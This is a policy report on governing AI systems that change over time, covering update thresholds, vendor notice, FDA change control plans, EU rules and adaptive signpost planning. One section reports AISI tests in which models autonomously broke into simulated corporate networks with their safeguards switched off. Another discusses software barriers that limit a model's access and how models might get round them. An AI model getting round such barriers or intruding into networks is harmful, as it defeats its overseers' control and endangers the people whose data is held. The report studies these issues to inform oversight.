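A threshold can also fail if each update is compared with the one before it instead of the last version reviewed. Suppose 50 in every 1,000 summaries leave out a fact that matters, and the agency reviews any update that raises this number by more than 5%. The supplier then makes ten updates that each raise it by 3%. Since 1.03¹⁰ is about 1.34, the number rises by 34%, to about 67 in every 1,000, but no single update triggers a review.

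| After update | Errors per 1,000 summaries | Rise from previous version | Rise from first approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.5 | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 53.0 | 3% | 6% |
| 7 | 61.5 | 3% | 23% |
| 10 | 67.2 | 3% | 34% |

The solution is to compare each update with the last version that reviewers examined. Every second update then exceeds the threshold. But if reviewers accept a 6% rise each time, errors are still 34% higher after ten updates and five reviews. The agency therefore also needs a fixed ceiling on errors. If the ceiling were 60 errors per 1,000, the seventh update would exceed it, whatever earlier reviewers had accepted.

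Small changes are also hard to measure. The agency would have to check about 336,000 summaries from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 51.5 errors with an ordinary statistical test. It would need about 2,900 to have the same chance of detecting the full rise to 67.2. Comparing with the last reviewed version also makes detection easier, because the accumulated change is larger.

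A tight threshold and a small test together produce false alarms. If the agency checks 3,000 summaries from each of two equally good versions, using different files for each, the newer version will look more than 5% worse about a third of the time by chance. Running both versions on the same files reduces this problem. Since the vendor may have retired the older version by then, the agency should keep that version's outputs and scores along with the test files.

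Rules for AI developers have the same weakness. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares EU and US rules for advanced AI that companies use internally. In its example, a company assesses a system in January, then adjusts it daily through February with more training, new tools and different workflows. By March the system may be able to do much more, but if the company judged each adjustment immaterial, it has had nothing to report.

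In all the rules that rely on such triggers, the developer decides which changes are material. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires a new assessment when a developer has reasonable grounds to think its safety case has been "materially undermined". California and New York let large developers write their own criteria for when a model has changed enough to require disclosure. Both states also require quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. This limits how long changes can build up unreported, but regulators receive only the summaries, not the underlying test data.

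Kwon and Casper analysed legal texts, so their work shows that companies could exploit this gap, but not that any company has. Their analysis also covers developers' own systems, not public services. But US agencies have similar discretion, because OMB lets each one write its own reassessment requirements. The manager who wants an update may also be the one who decides it is minor. If the agency adopted aviation's rule, that manager would have to show a reviewer that the old evidence still applied.

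### Updates that nobody announces

An agency cannot compare a system before and after an update it does not know about. Microsoft keeps the weights of a released model fixed, but the benefits agency may not deal with Microsoft directly. If it buys the summaries from a software supplier that rents the model, the supplier could switch models, rewrite the instructions or change which documents the model receives, all without changing the screen that caseworkers see.

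CERRE gives a hospital example in which even an announcement to the right customer might not be enough. One AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery. Another monitors patients on the ward afterwards and uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm. The maker of the first system updates it to estimate elderly patients' risk more accurately. The update follows a plan that the maker declared in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But the ward system now receives estimates unlike those its own maker tested it with, so its warnings may get worse even though nobody has changed it.

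OMB's monitoring rule makes the agency responsible for detecting such changes. None of the seven minimum practices requires a vendor to give notice of them, so the agency has to put that requirement in the contract. It could require the vendor to name the exact model version with every summary and to give 60 days' notice of any change to the model, its instructions or its sources. OMB also encourages contract terms that favour "continuous improvement", and an agency that adopts them should expect more updates to review.

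Article 25 of the EU's AI Act goes further and requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The July 2026 amendments introduced fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching this duty. The duty protects the provider more than the office that uses the system, so the office still needs its own contract terms.

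A supplier may forget to report a change, even if the contract requires it. The agency can look for unreported changes by running the same few hundred closed cases through the system every week. The model may word a summary differently each time, so the test should count missing facts and ignore the wording. When systems feed one another, as in the hospital, each owner also needs a list of the other owners to warn before an update.

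### When attackers improve and the system does not

The risk can grow even if the model, its instructions and its use all stay the same. The agency's security approval relies on assumptions about attackers, such as how much skill, time and money they would need to break into its network and steal claimants' files. AISI's tests show how quickly AI changed these requirements during 2026.

In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. It did so in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. The network's builders had placed weaknesses in it that led from one step to the next.

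AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a harder test called Zero Energy, which uses a simulated company network. The network's designers analysed the likely threats to it, had its security design reviewed, and did not plant a way in, so the models had to find one themselves.

| Model | Complete break-ins on Zero Energy |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs |
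| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated technical fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security staff defended the network, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The results therefore do not measure the chance of a break-in at a real agency or what a member of the public could do with the released model. The two networks also differ, so the rise from three in ten to twelve in twelve is not a growth rate. Still, in April the best model usually failed on the easier network, and by December two models succeeded every time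 on the harder one.

Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's estimates, from other tests, of how quickly the length of cyber tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability is doubling. The estimated doubling time was eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months by February 2026.

Attackers may not need the newest hosted models, either, because anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI found open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months. If the gap stayed the same, open models could match the December results between April and July 2027. AISI cautions that its finding does not predict whether open models will repeat the most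 recent jumps.

A trigger that fires only when the agency's own system changes would miss all of this. The EU and Canadian definitions both require a change to the system or to what people use it for. OMB's monitoring rule is broader because it includes "unforeseen circumstances", but someone at the agency still has to decide what to look for.

Zietsman's third kind of trigger, a stated assumption, would catch such a change. The approval could record that it assumes no AI model can break into a well-secured network without human help. It would name AISI's published tests as the evidence to watch, one complete success as the threshold, and an official who must read each new result and, if it meets the threshold, open a review within, say, two weeks. With the threshold set at Zero Energy, the review would have begun in December. If the agency had chosen the first success on the weaker network,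 the review would have begun in April, leaving almost eight months to limit which files the model can reach and to install security repairs faster. The earlier threshold would also produce more reviews that find nothing urgent.

Agencies without staff to follow such tests can rely on a public warning. After the Zero Energy result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that organisations must reassess their resilience now, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. An approval can state that such a warning from the national cyber agency automatically opens a review. The benefits office needs its own measurement for forged payslips, because no cyber agency will warn it about them. For example, it could check a random sample of payslips with employers each month and open a review if the share of forgeries passes a set level.

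## Approving future changes in advance

Reviewers can sometimes judge a change before anyone makes it. If the maker of a hospital device plans to retrain its model on next year's scans, a regulator can examine the retraining method once instead of every update. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this with a predetermined change control plan. The FDA approves the plan along with the device, and the plan lists later changes that the maker may introduce without a new application.

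FDA proposed the idea in 2019, and according to the law firm Covington, in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the first plans emerged as early as 2020. Congress wrote them into law in December 2022. FDA published its final guidance on plans for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), in December 2024, and FDA issued the current version under the same title in August 2025. Both versions divide a plan into three parts:

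1. The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it, and how the device should perform afterwards. FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the maker can test.
2. The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it against pass marks fixed in advance, and release the update. Developers must not have access to the test data. If a new version fails because of something in the plan itself, the maker records the failure and does not release it.
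3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, then considers how the changes affect one another and what they add up to.

In the 2024 text, FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the last modified one. The comparison with the original catches small declines that add up over many updates.

Plans are optional, as FDA staff explained in a January 2025 webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025). Without one, a maker can still apply for permission for each significant change. But a maker that has a plan must follow it, because FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction if a device departs from the plan. Changing the plan generally requires a new application.

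### A patient monitor from approval to update

One hypothetical device in the guidance is software for intensive care units. It reads a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when it detects that the patient is becoming unstable. The maker's plan is to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms. The retrained model must still detect nearly as many real emergencies as the original device, within a margin fixed in the plan.

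FDA uses letters in place of numbers, so suppose the original model detects 90% of emergencies and the margin is three percentage points. The maker has to show that the retrained model detects more than 87%. If it detects 89.5% of 1,850 test emergencies, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 88.1% to 90.9%, and the model passes. If it detects 89.5% of 300, the interval runs from about 86% to 93%, and the model fails because its true rate could plausibly be below 87%. A pass mark is therefore of little use unless the plan also sets the size of the test.

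In FDA's example, the retrained model passes and false alarms fall significantly. The maker updates the label, tells users, records the change in its own quality system and releases the update without needing to ask FDA again.

Later in the example, the maker retrains the model and finds that it can now predict instability before it begins. The maker wants to advertise this, but its plan contains no method for testing predictions, so it has to file a new application. FDA sets similar limits in its other examples.

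| Device | Allowed under the plan | Needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesion software | Running on phones whose cameras meet a set standard | Using heat-sensing cameras, or giving the software to patients instead of clinicians |
| Ventilator settings software | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |
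| Feeding tube X-ray software | Detecting more misplaced tubes, or reading images from more X-ray machines | Detecting collapsed lungs on the same X-rays |

The ventilator maker planned the right change but did not test it in the agreed way. The X-ray maker's new function was as accurate as the old one, but the maker still had to apply because it had never listed that use. FDA says most changes to what a device is for would be hard to assess in advance.

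### How many devices have a plan

Of the 168 AI devices FDA authorised in 2024, 28 (16.7%) had a plan for future changes, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. FDA's radiology panel reviewed 15 of these 28 devices. US companies made 17 of the 28, and companies from eight other countries made the rest.

Those 28 are from a single year. More than 1,400 AI devices had been authorised by the end of 2025, according to *Vibe Medicine* (2026), and the share with plans may differ considerably between older and newer devices. The count also covers makers that obtained a plan, whether or not they used it.

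*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under a plan approved in advance to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. The plan required the new version to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity and specificity (the shares of sick and healthy patients it classifies correctly). The developers kept each patient's data in either the training set or the test set, never both, and checked that no subgroup of patients did worse than before. These conditions are strict, but a single update can't show whether such plans keep devices safe in general.

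### The EU's version

Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has a similar rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. A change to such a system or its performance is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the first conformity assessment and recorded it in the technical documentation. The provider must also document the technical measures that will keep the system compliant as it changes.

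*Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) notes that the United States leaves such decisions to each sector's regulator, while the EU regulates continual learning in high-risk systems through the AI Act. The European rule therefore covers benefits offices, unlike the FDA's.

The European rule also involves less outside checking. The FDA examines a plan before it authorises the device, but in Europe the provider of a benefits system does its own assessment, so it can both write and approve the list of future changes.

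A recital in the Act describes continued learning as a system automatically adapting how it carries out its functions, which a hosted model with fixed weights doesn't do. A provider that wanted to plan for replacing the model would have to rely on the Act's general definition of substantial modification, and it is still unclear how specific such a plan must be.

### Retraining a model that sorts documents

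OMB lets each US agency write its own reassessment requirements, so the benefits agency could put a similar plan in its impact assessment. Like a European provider, the agency would be approving its own plan, so the internal reviewer's independence would matter more.

The method suits a model with one narrow task. Say the agency runs its own small model that sorts incoming documents into 30 types, such as payslips, leases and medical certificates. Employers keep changing their payslip layouts, so staff want to retrain the model every three months on documents that caseworkers have sorted by hand.

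| Part of the plan | What the agency could write |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain every three months on newer documents, keeping the same 30 types |
| Modification protocol: testing | Use 200 documents of each type that the developers have never seen. Require 97% correct overall, at least 90% for every type, and no more than one point below the first approved version |
| Modification protocol: release | Run the new version beside the old one for a week. Switch back later if caseworkers have to re-sort more than 5% of documents |
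| Impact assessment | A misfiled medical certificate could delay a payment, so caseworkers search the other folders before they refuse a claim for lack of one |

Every document has a right answer that a clerk can confirm, and the model can only choose one of 30 labels, so it can't offer opinions about claimants however good it becomes. If managers later want it to spot forged payslips, they will be using the same documents for a new purpose, as the X-ray maker did with collapsed lungs, and the agency should review that use from the beginning.

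### Replacing a general-purpose model

The agency cannot describe the changes to its summarising model in the same way, because it does not control what later models can do. At most, it could write today that it will move to the vendor's next model, which is not the kind of specific, testable change FDA asks for.

A test chosen in advance can miss a fault nobody expected. The agency's first model left out dates, so the agency's test counts missing facts. The next model includes every date and passes easily. But it is also better at noticing patterns, and it sometimes adds that a claimant's bank deposits "may suggest undeclared work". The test doesn't check for such comments, because the first model never made them. Some caseworkers start treating those claimants as suspects.

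FDA has not settled the matter for medical devices either. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. Covington stresses that the paper is neither guidance nor policy. In it, FDA asks how device makers can detect and respond to updates by the underlying model's supplier, for example through contracts and technical controls. FDA also suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information with it for device makers to refer to. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), that information could include commitments to give notice of updates, but FDA acknowledges that developers have limited incentive to disclose it. The professional society RAPS reports in *GenAI* that by November FDA had more than 500 comments with widely differing advice.

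### Fixing the limits instead of describing the model

A plan could set what any model may do in the system and what tests it must pass first, without describing the next model. For example, the agency might allow a model to read one claimant's file at a time and write in one summary box, with no internet access and no connection to payments. Any model that passed the tests could then replace the current one.

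FDA's discussion paper gives this some support. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such devices authorised and so benefits if there is a workable route to authorisation, quotes FDA as wanting to evaluate the final device as people will use it, "not the foundation model standing alone". A maker could retest a modified device on the same capabilities, and a change control plan is one way to arrange this. The tests would include attempts to push the device beyond its permitted scope, and would also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure.

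Innolitics also describes a product with built-in limits. In December 2025, FDA cleared an UpDoc device in which a language model handles the conversation while a fixed protocol operates behind it. Replacing the model in such a device might change its conversations with patients, but it would not change the protocol.

Limits like this are the strongest part of the argument. A model with no route to the payments system can't stop a payment, whatever else it can do. But the software has to enforce the limit, because an instruction not to comment on fraud depends on the model's behaviour, which may change each time the model is replaced. Even a technical barrier depends on an assumption about how good models are at getting round it, and AISI's network tests suggest that the agency should recheck that assumption often. A barrier also can't stop a summary from influencing the caseworker who reads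 it.

The pass marks are weaker because they cover only the faults that someone thought to test for, and the tests can miss even those faults if they are rare. If 3,000 test summaries contain no unfounded suspicion, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000 (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval is roughly three divided by the number of tests). At that rate, an agency that produces two million summaries a year could wrongly place 2,000 claimants under suspicion.

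Checking 3,000 summaries at ten minutes each takes 500 hours, or about three caseworkers for the month that the government cloud allows. The agency would be tempted to have another AI model do the marking. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the FDA's guidance on change control plans sets no thresholds for showing that such an AI judge is accurate. It also warns that judges from different model families can share errors, although the evidence for this comes mainly from preprints. For medical devices, it proposes an independent clinical evaluation of any update that an AI judge selected. The agency could similarly have caseworkers mark a few hundred randomly chosen summaries without seeing the AI's marks.

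Reusing the test is another risk. Staff will probably adjust the instructions for each new model until it passes, and after several rounds the instructions may work well on those files but less well on others. The agency closes new cases every week, so it can keep a fresh set for the final test.

The agency can also add a third result besides pass and fail. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) sets out a theory for an AI that decides on a series of studies while its method keeps changing. The AI may accept a finding, decline it, or defer to a human expert. Similarly, caseworkers could read a few hundred of the new model's summaries without a checklist and note anything the old model never did. If a summary included a remark about undeclared work, for example, the new model would go to a full review even if it had passed every test. Reading the summaries would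 catch common surprises but not rare ones, and a very different model might end up in full review anyway.

With those additions, a plan for the summaries is still worth writing. The first approval took six months from test to use, partly because the agency had to decide what to test, what counted as good enough and who would sign. If it settles these questions in advance, a month may be enough for an ordinary replacement. The plan should cover only summarising, not the drafting of decisions.

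FDA's rule for failed updates is harder to apply here. A device maker whose new version fails can leave the old one in hospitals, but the agency will lose its old model in July even if the replacement fails in June. The agency's plan therefore has to name what will take over, such as a second vendor's model that has already passed the same tests, or enough caseworkers to read the files themselves.

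## Planning for several possible rates of progress

A plan for replacing one model covers the next eighteen months. The benefits agency also has to decide how many caseworkers to train, how long its contracts should run and how to check payslips, and those decisions will outlast several models. The right choices depend partly on how fast AI improves, which most forecasters have underestimated. The agency can prepare for several rates of progress and decide now what evidence would make it change its plans.

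### Four scenarios without probabilities

In the OECD working paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four ways AI could develop by 2030. They reviewed the research, interviewed nine technical experts, and listed what drives progress and what might interrupt it. They then extended existing trends to put rough numbers on each scenario, and an OECD expert group reviewed the result. Their evidence ends in October 2025.

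| Scenario | Assumption about the time horizon | Software tasks AI can finish by mid-2030, at 50% success | Problem-solving level (5 is human) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | It doubles once more, then stops growing | 4 hours | 2 |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | 3 |
| Progress continues | It keeps doubling every seven months | 24 days | 4 |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling is 10% faster than the last | More than a month | 5 |

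These are 24-hour days, so 24 days is about 14 working weeks. Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% figure relatively arbitrary. They calculate that AI would reach the fastest scenario's level in 2027 if each doubling were 30% faster than the last, and in 2034 if each were 3% faster.

They give no probabilities because they consider the evidence too weak to rule out any of the four scenarios. The experts they interviewed mostly expected something between slower and continued progress, but had little confidence in their predictions. Some thought a halt was plausible, and some thought it plausible that AI would surpass people at most tasks.

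Without probabilities, a planner can't calculate each plan's average cost and choose the cheapest. But the planner can check whether a plan would be tolerable in every scenario, and find out where it fails first. The weakness of this approach is that it treats all four scenarios equally, even after new evidence has made one less likely.

Such evidence came quickly. The paper appeared in February 2026, the same month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Even the low end of METR's estimate for that model was above the stalled scenario's four hours for 2030. By November, GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, close to the slower scenario's 48 hours for 2030. Progress could still stall, but at a much higher level. Hobbs and colleagues note that AI might advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau.

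The time horizon is also a poor guide to which scenario is coming true. GPT-5's horizon was 137 minutes in August 2025. If the first doubling takes seven months in every scenario, the horizon would reach about 8 hours by November 2026 with slowing progress, 10 with continued progress and 11 with accelerating progress. METR's measurements are not precise enough to distinguish these numbers, even though the same assumptions lead to enormous differences by 2030. A public body would do better to watch for signs that its own arrangements are failing, whatever the scenario.

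Different abilities may also improve at different rates. In one variation, which Hobbs and colleagues call "Forgetful AI", models become much better at reasoning but still can't reliably retain what they learn on the job. Such a model might write an excellent letter about a disputed claim but lose track of the dispute after three months.

Other planners use three rates instead of four. The British government's *AI Scenarios 2030* groups its five scenarios by whether progress slows, continues or takes off. Xavier recommends that public institutions make their rules workable under three similar rates. The benefits agency can treat a halt as an extreme case of slowing, since both would call for much the same response.

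### Options, limits and signposts

Planners of transport and flood defences have dealt with uncertain futures for decades. In *Adaptive policies, policy analysis, and policy-making* (2001), Walker, Rahman and Cave proposed that governments start with a basic policy and write down the conditions it needs to succeed. They would then choose measurements, called signposts, to show when those conditions are failing, and prepare a response for each. A response might protect the policy, correct it or take advantage of an unexpected opportunity. If the policy's basic assumptions no longer held, they would start again.

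Haasnoot, Kwakkel, Walker and ter Maat developed this into a map of possible routes in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013), using water management in the Dutch Rhine delta as their example. In outline, a planner who follows both papers would:

1. List the options, including any that would make sense only later.
2. Find the condition under which each option stops doing its job. A flood wall might be high enough until the sea has risen by 50 centimetres.
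3. Estimate when each scenario would bring about that condition. The same wall might last until 2050 in one scenario and 2080 in another.
4. Work out which options can follow which, and begin with steps that keep the later ones open.
5. Choose signposts and set their values early enough to leave time for the switch.

Looking for the condition before the date has a practical advantage. If the forecast changes, the planner has to revise only the date.

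The lead time is the time from the signpost's warning to a working replacement. The warning must come at least one lead time before the old option fails. If the wall will be too low in 2050 and raising it takes fifteen years, the warning has to come by 2035. A warning in 2045, even if much more accurate, would leave the town without adequate protection for ten years.

### London's flood defences

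London has used an adaptive plan, Thames Estuary 2100, since 2012. It covers 330 kilometres of walls and embankments and nine major barriers and gates, including the Thames Barrier, which closes to keep storm tides out of the city. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* lists seven options for when the barrier no longer gives enough protection, including upgrading it, storing flood water on marshes and building a new barrier downstream.

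The plan's signposts are ten indicators of change, from sea level and river flows to people and property, according to the University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021). The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* schedules a review of the indicators every five years and an update of the whole plan every ten. The 2021 review found that sea level rise had accelerated in recent decades and that climate change was making the defences deteriorate faster. The first full update followed in 2023, and the agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists what changed.

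| | 2012 plan | 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| Raise walls upstream of the barrier by | 2065 | 2050 |
| Raise walls downstream by | 2040 | 2040 |
| Time allowed for planning the downstream work | 5 years | 10 to 15 years |
| Choose the barrier's successor by | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the successor working by | 2070 | 2070 |

The upstream walls affect how long the barrier lasts. Higher walls let the Environment Agency admit higher tides without closing the gates, which leaves more time for maintenance. The date for choosing a successor moved earlier because the agency decided that planning and approval would take longer. The barrier's expected end date stayed at 2070, but the lead time grew from 20 years to 30, a change that a review of sea levels alone would have missed.

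The plan also fixes the heights that the walls must reach but allows the deadlines to change. If the sea rises faster than expected, engineers have to raise the walls to the same heights sooner.

Keeping options open costs money. The costs and benefits of four of the seven options are now very similar, so the Environment Agency is keeping all seven until it decides, and it needs rights to land for each. Its areas of interest for a new barrier cover 4 square kilometres at Long Reach and 7 at Gravesend Reach, where demand for land is very high.

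In August 2026 the Environment Agency added a summary of its 15-year monitoring review to its *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* page. Later that month, according to Greenwich Wire (2026), the Financial Times reported that senior officials had told ministers the Thames Barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060 because its gates were closing more often than expected. The published deadlines are still 2040 for choosing an option and 2070 for having the new defence in place. But if the officials are right and the work takes 30 years, the option must be chosen between 2020 and 2030. The Environment Agency had already planned to reassess the options by 2030, which would be the latest possible date for the choice even if the barrier lasts until 2060.

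The plan's cost and funding are also uncertain. The Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* puts the cost of the whole plan from 2023 to 2100, including a new barrier, at £16.2 billion. The officials' estimate for the barrier alone was at least £20 billion, according to the IET's *Thames Barrier may need 20bn replacement decades earlier than predicted*. UK Climate Risk's *TE2100 Advisory Group* records that the plan's advisory group had already written to the environment secretary to ask for legal force in spatial planning and a long-term source of funding. Even a signpost that gives decades of warning can achieve little if nobody has the money or authority to act on it.

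### Three rates of progress in a benefits office

The benefits agency has much less time, because AI models can change a great deal in the year it might take to build a new computer system, while sea level changes little over the same period.

Suppose an agency's caseworkers check payslips by eye. Today one payslip in 1,000 is forged, and the agency estimates that it could not afford the wrong payments if the rate reached 8 in 1,000. The lasting solution is a data link to employers' payroll records, which would take eleven months to build. The agency counts forgeries in a monthly sample, so its information can be a month old, which brings the full lead time to twelve months.

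Suppose also that forgeries double every twelve months if AI progress slows, every six if it continues and every three if it accelerates. Nobody has measured this relationship, so these numbers only illustrate the method. The latest safe value for the signpost is then

s = f × 2^(−L/d)

where f is the level at which the old option fails, L is the lead time, and d is the doubling time in the same units as L. With f at 8 in 1,000 and L at twelve months, s is 4 in 1,000 for slow progress, 2 for continued progress and 0.5 for accelerating progress. Forgeries have already passed 0.5, so if progress accelerates, this signpost is too late before the agency has even set it.

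Say the agency chooses 2 in 1,000, the value for the middle rate.

| | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgeries reach 2 in 1,000 | Month 12 | Month 6 | Month 3 |
| Payroll link is ready | Month 24 | Month 18 | Month 15 |
| Forgeries reach 8 in 1,000 | Month 36 | Month 18 | Month 9 |
| Result | A year early | Just in time | Six months late |

If progress slows, the agency pays for the link a year before it needs it. If progress accelerates, forgeries reach 32 in 1,000 by the time the link is ready. Building the link today would narrow the gap from six months to two months, but the agency would be building it two years too early if progress were slow. A cheaper solution is to prepare a second response that the agency can start much faster.

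| Rate of progress | Signpost | Response | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows | In two half-yearly tests in a row, the newest models make no fewer errors on the agency's closed cases | Turn temporary checking jobs into permanent ones and train the staff | 9 months |
| Continues | Forged payslips reach 2 in 1,000 | Build the payroll link | 12 months |
| Accelerates | Forged payslips reach 4 in 1,000 while the link is still more than six months away | Call employers before paying large new claims | 3 months |

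In the accelerating case, forgeries reach 4 in 1,000 in month 6. The agency learns this by month 7 and needs two months to hire and train callers, who start in month 9, when checking by eye stops being enough. The callers then have to deal with a rapidly growing number of forgeries for six months, so the agency should test in advance how many claims they can handle.

Slow progress needs its own signpost because it would invalidate a different assumption. The agency may have hired temporary staff on two-year contracts to catch the model's errors, expecting that a better model would make the staff unnecessary before their contracts end. With a nine-month lead time, it has to know by month 15 whether such a model will arrive in time. Waiting for its own next two models would take up to three years. Running the newest models on its closed cases every six months could give it an answer by month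 12.

Two of these signposts can be triggered at the same time. For example, better image models might help forgers while new language models summarise claims no better than earlier ones. Each response depends only on the measurement for its own signpost, so the agency doesn't have to decide which scenario it is in.

The measurements also have to be accurate enough. If the agency checks 3,000 payslips a month and 2 in 1,000 are forgeries, it will find six a month on average, but five or fewer in about 45% of months. A three-month average would be steadier but would rely on older data, which lengthens the lead time. The Environment Agency has a similar problem with the barrier. It closed 50 times in the unusually stormy winter of 2013–14, but one such winter isn't enough to show that the barrier is wearing out early.

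### Rules that tighten when progress speeds up

Xavier's untested framework for public institutions, from April 2026, brings some of these ideas into AI governance. It has six layers:

1. Monitor what models can do, including how long they can work without help and how reliable they are in the institution's own field.
2. Sort uses by type of risk, by how sensitive the service is and by how easily staff can reverse an error.
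3. Write "if-then" rules in advance, so that certain capabilities or incidents automatically lead to tighter access, independent review, more human oversight or suspension.
4. Combine several safeguards, such as access limits, logs and attempts to break the system, because any one of them may fail.
5. Redesign the work around the AI, with clear duties, training and powers to override it.
6. Review the arrangements on a fixed cycle, and include incidents, near misses and changes in how much the AI does alone.

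The third layer is closest to a signpost with a prepared response, but Xavier gives no values for the triggers and doesn't discuss lead times. An automatic if-then rule can still take effect too late. For example, a rule that requires more human oversight is little use if the agency needs nine months to train the people.

A fixed trigger can also become outdated. Reuel and Undheim's *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (2024) criticised the EU AI Act for identifying the riskiest general-purpose models partly by whether training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Better algorithms could produce the same capabilities with far fewer operations, and developers could train models just below the threshold. Article 51 lets the Commission change the threshold through a delegated act, although Reuel and Undheim wrote that the Act had no provision for updating it. The threshold stays the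 same until the Commission amends it.

Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that continued, a limit on training computing power left unchanged for four years would let through models that would have needed 64 times as much computing power to train when the limit was set.

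Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes requirements that change with the rate of progress. The proposal is based on a banking rule introduced after the 2008 financial crisis, which lets regulators make banks hold more capital when credit grows unusually fast. A public coordinator would track a "Capability Surge Index" for the leading AI developers. When the index rose quickly, developers would have to do more testing, accept more independent audits and release systems more slowly. The requirements would relax when it rose more slowly, which Mehta thinks would help them last through changes of government.

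The index would start from an estimate of how much damage each model could do if it went wrong:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the effective computing power used in training, A is how independently the model can act, and R is how widely people and other systems depend on it. A and R run from 0 to 1. Alongside the index, the coordinator would consider scores on standard tests of AI agents and whether any model had crossed a danger threshold set in advance. The coordinator would have to explain its decision publicly but would not have to follow the index mechanically.

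The index could miss a surge in independence that happens across all developers at once, because Mehta defines A and R relative to the most independent and most widely used models so far. If every developer's models became twice as independent in the same year, A would stay the same for all of them. The agent tests might detect the surge, so they are more important than their supporting role suggests.

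Mehta acknowledges other limits. Nobody can yet measure the three quantities well, developers would have reason to manipulate them, and precise-looking ratios could give false assurance. The proposal covers systems that developers use internally, and it would begin as a voluntary pilot. AI also has no equivalent of the central bank that can rescue banks in a crisis.

A public body could borrow the basic idea for its own schedule. If it wants a full review each time the best models' time horizon has grown eightfold, the interval is three doubling times:

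| Doubling time | Interval between full reviews |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 21 months |
| 4 months | 12 months |
| 3.6 months | about 11 months |

The time horizon is a weak guide to benefits claims, so it would provide only a rough way to adjust the review calendar. Adjustments would also come late, because researchers can measure a new doubling time only after it has begun.

### When developers promise to act

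AI companies have made if-then commitments too. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its models' capabilities advanced faster than its safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this unilateral commitment. Mehta notes that the new version replaced the earlier promises to pause or halt with Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports.

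Anthropic argued that a developer that stopped alone could make the world less safe, because less careful competitors would then set the pace, but its critics thought it had broken a promise. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, according to the centre's newsletter *AISN #86* (2026).

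Anthropic may be right about the effects of a lone pause. But it already had competitors in 2023, and a promise to pause only mattered if it held when pausing would hurt the company. Anthropic made the promise when that harm was far off, and it could cancel the promise on its own as the harm came closer. Anyone who had planned around a pause could still watch for the same signposts, but could no longer count on the response.

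The second event concerned a threshold that Anthropic kept in its policy, for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. The threshold applies if the company either observes the speed-up or expects it. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met this threshold. It based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

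Counting expected models fits the lead-time rule, since waiting for proof may leave no time to prepare. It also gives the company more discretion, because outsiders can't easily check when its expectations changed. METR had published its evidence of a twofold speed-up five days before the filing, and separately said that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. An outside evaluator with the same data might have declared the threshold met earlier, based on observed evidence.

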